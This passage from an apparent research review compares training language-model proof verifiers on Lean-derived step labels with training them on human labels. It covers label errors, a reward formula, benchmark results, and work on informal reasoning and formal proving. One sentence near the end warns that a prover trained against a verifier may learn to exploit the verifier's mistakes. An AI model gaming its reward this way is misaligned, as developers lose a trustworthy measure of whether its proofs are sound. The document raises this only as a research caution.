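The "correct" labels are fairly reliable, but the "incorrect" labels are much less so. In a blind check of 52 proofs labelled correct, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one, whereas it found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues traced many of these cases to failures in the Lean code, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction, and removed every proof whose first failure was of this kind. They kept the failures that the second model had classed as mathematical, but in the two largest of these classes Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Opus 5 can make mistakes too, but a large minority of the "incorrect" labels are probably wrong.

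One of their printed examples seems to contain such an error. The theorem is that among any 1,985 different natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, some four have a product that is a perfect fourth power. Nine primes are below 26, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of odd and even exponents, and two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a square. Step 5 of the proof repeatedly removes a pair with matching patterns until at most 512 numbers remain, and concludes that n numbers yield at least (n − 512)/2 pairs. LeanPRM labels this step an unjustified assumption, but the argument is sound because a matching pair must exist as long as more than 512 numbers remain, and each removal turns two numbers into one pair.

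Step 6 has a real gap because it counts the square roots of the products as if every pair had a different one. The pairs 2 × 8 and 1 × 16 both have the root 4. The gap is easy to fill, since two pairs with the same root already give four numbers whose product is a fourth power, but the proof doesn't fill it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both placed the first error at step 6. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues nevertheless present the example as a success for a longer-trained version of their verifier, which flagged step 5, matching the label. A high score on their benchmark, LeanPRM-Bench, may therefore partly reflect agreement with the labelling system's mistakes.

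### What the LeanPRM verifiers learned

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to read a theorem and its informal proof, label each step and give an overall verdict. The verifier never saw any Lean. Its reward for a proof with at least one error was

$$r=0.7\,R_c R_i+0.3\,V,$$

where R_c is the share of correct steps that it labelled correct, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labelled incorrect, and V is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the last two steps of a six-step proof are incorrect and the verifier flags only the last one. Then R_c is 1, R_i is 1/2 and V is 1, so the reward is 0.65. Accepting every step would make both R_i and V zero and earn nothing. For an error-free proof, the verifier earns the step part of the reward only if it accepts every step.

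They trained two more copies of the same model for the same number of updates. One learned from PRM800K's human labels, and the other practised solving 19,200 mathematics problems with a reward for the final answer. The table gives each benchmark's own measure of accuracy, as a percentage. Claude Fable 5.1, which had no special training for the task, is included for comparison.

| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
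|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained on solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

The verifier trained on Lean labels beat the one trained on human labels on four of the five benchmarks. LeanPRM-Bench is weaker evidence because its proofs and labels come from the same process as the training data. The strongest evidence comes from IMO-GradingBench, where people graded the proofs and the Lean-trained verifier scored 9.4 points higher. An 8-billion-parameter version also improved on that benchmark and on Hard2Verify, but training barely changed its scores on ProcessBench and PRMBench.

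Human labels worked better on ProcessBench, which consists of short solutions similar to those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that the labelling rules explain most of the difference, but they have not tested this. LeanPRM marks any unjustified step as an error, while ProcessBench does so only if the missing justification makes the solution invalid.

Practice at solving problems raised one copy of the model's accuracy on the kind of problem it practiced from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its scores as a verifier stayed the same or fell. This is a reason for caution about expecting practice on formal proofs to improve informal reasoning, since solving a problem is much closer to checking a solution than writing Lean is to writing English.

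The Lean-trained verifier's practical benefit is still modest. When it chose one proof from 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, human graders had marked its choice correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the verifier trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from Lean. PRM800K and LeanPRM differ in their problems and style of solution as well as in how they were labelled, so the advantage could come from training on full proofs. Researchers could test this by having a language model label every step of LeanPRM's own proofs without Lean, then training another verifier on those labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this. If the two verifiers performed equally well, developers could skip the Lean code.

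Their experiment also doesn't show whether a model can learn to judge informal arguments by studying formal ones, because they trained their verifier only on ordinary language. FoVer, a 2025 method, tests this more directly by training step verifiers on formal reasoning labelled by Z3 and Isabelle, then evaluating them on reasoning in ordinary language.

### Informal reasoning as a help in formal proving

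There is stronger evidence for the reverse, that informal reasoning helps a model write formal proofs. Removing the informal drafts from *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, for instance, lowered its score. *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains a prover to write an informal thought before each tactic. In the proof about x² + 2x + 2, the thought before the `have` line might be that the expression is one more than a square, which suggests what the line should claim.

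*MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writing an informal proof first helps current general-purpose models produce formal proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were each given the same 21 undergraduate-level problems. In one version of the test, the model worked directly from the formal statement. In the other, it first wrote a proof in ordinary language and then translated it into Lean. Writing the informal proof first doubled the number of successes, from 10 of 63 attempts to 20. Each total counts the same 21 problems three times, so the evidence is weaker than 63 separate problems would provide. The informal proof also gave the model more text in which to think, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

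Informal hints don't help every prover. Yuan and colleagues added a hint to each Lean problem, based on the answer to its multiple-choice question. The hints helped the general models DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 but substantially lowered the scores of two versions of Goedel-Prover. Both versions had probably seen few such prompts in training, so the hints may have disrupted what these provers had learned to do with a bare Lean statement.

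The best informal proof is sometimes a poor guide to writing a formal one. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) gives the example of number theory problems whose variables have a limited range. A person narrows the range and then reasons about divisibility to avoid checking every case. In Lean, checking every case is often easier, so the researchers instructed their model to ignore the informal argument for such problems.

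### The case for training on informal proofs

The most direct way to improve informal reasoning is to practise it. *DeepTheorem* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and the later DeepInsight train models on proofs in ordinary language. DeepTheorem uses theorems whose outcome a program can check, for example because the training data records whether a given version of the theorem is true. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a trained verifier to judge the whole informal proof.

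This approach has clear advantages over Lean. The model practises the skill its developers want, so they don't have to hope it will transfer. Nobody has to translate anything into Lean, and the training can cover subjects for which Lean lacks the basic definitions. Yuan and colleagues could not state 23 of their 321 problems in Lean because of gaps in Mathlib, and some candidate problems in Riemannian geometry could not be stated in Lean either.

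The weakness of informal training is its reward. If the model only has to decide whether a theorem is true, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a good proof, as it did on the ProverQA puzzles. A trained verifier can score the proof itself, but a prover may learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Lean labels could help here even if formal practice does not transfer. A verifier like LeanPRM's could supply the reward for informal training, as its developers suggest, but one that beats a random choice by only a few points is not yet safe to train a prover against.

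### Why general models now do well in Lean

General-purpose models recently became very good at formal proof, which could be transfer in the opposite direction, from broad reasoning ability to Lean. In March 2026, however, the LongCat researchers concluded that formal proving does not readily emerge from general reasoning or coding skill. They gave several models 32 attempts at each problem. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proved 56.2% of miniF2F and 1.2% of PutnamBench, while the specialised Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 88.1% and 6.7%. By October, EasyProver had solved almost all of PutnamBench with the general-purpose Fable 5.

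EasyProver's newer model, much larger budget and constant feedback from Lean partly explain why the two results differ. Feedback seems to matter a great deal. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 answered 64.2% of the direct-answer questions correctly but proved only 10.6% of the problems in Lean. When it ran as an agent that could use Lean and search the library, it proved 21 problems it had previously failed to prove. Most of the agents' successful proofs were short and had no intermediate lemmas, which suggests that the model already had the main idea and needed help expressing it in Lean.

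*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) supports this reading. It tested models in a new formal language so that they could not rely on proofs they had seen in training. General models could often plan a proof but made serious errors when writing it in the required notation. The paper notes that even a brilliant logician would make some errors in a language they had just learned.

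But knowing Lean's notation is not enough to write proofs either. In the LongCat tests, Gemini 3 Pro produced an acceptable Lean translation of 90.8% of the PutnamBench problems within eight attempts, as judged by Lean and another language model. It still proved almost none of them in Lean. Writing a proof also requires knowing, for example, which lemmas Mathlib contains and which tactics work on which goals. A model could learn this from formal practice in training or from trial and error with Lean while it works on a problem.

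Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the recent progress comes from each source, because the companies don't publish how much Lean their models trained on. A company could find out by training two otherwise identical models, one with Lean data and one without, and testing both in Lean with the same tools. With very little extra work, it could also give both models new informal problems to test whether the Lean data had improved reasoning in ordinary language.
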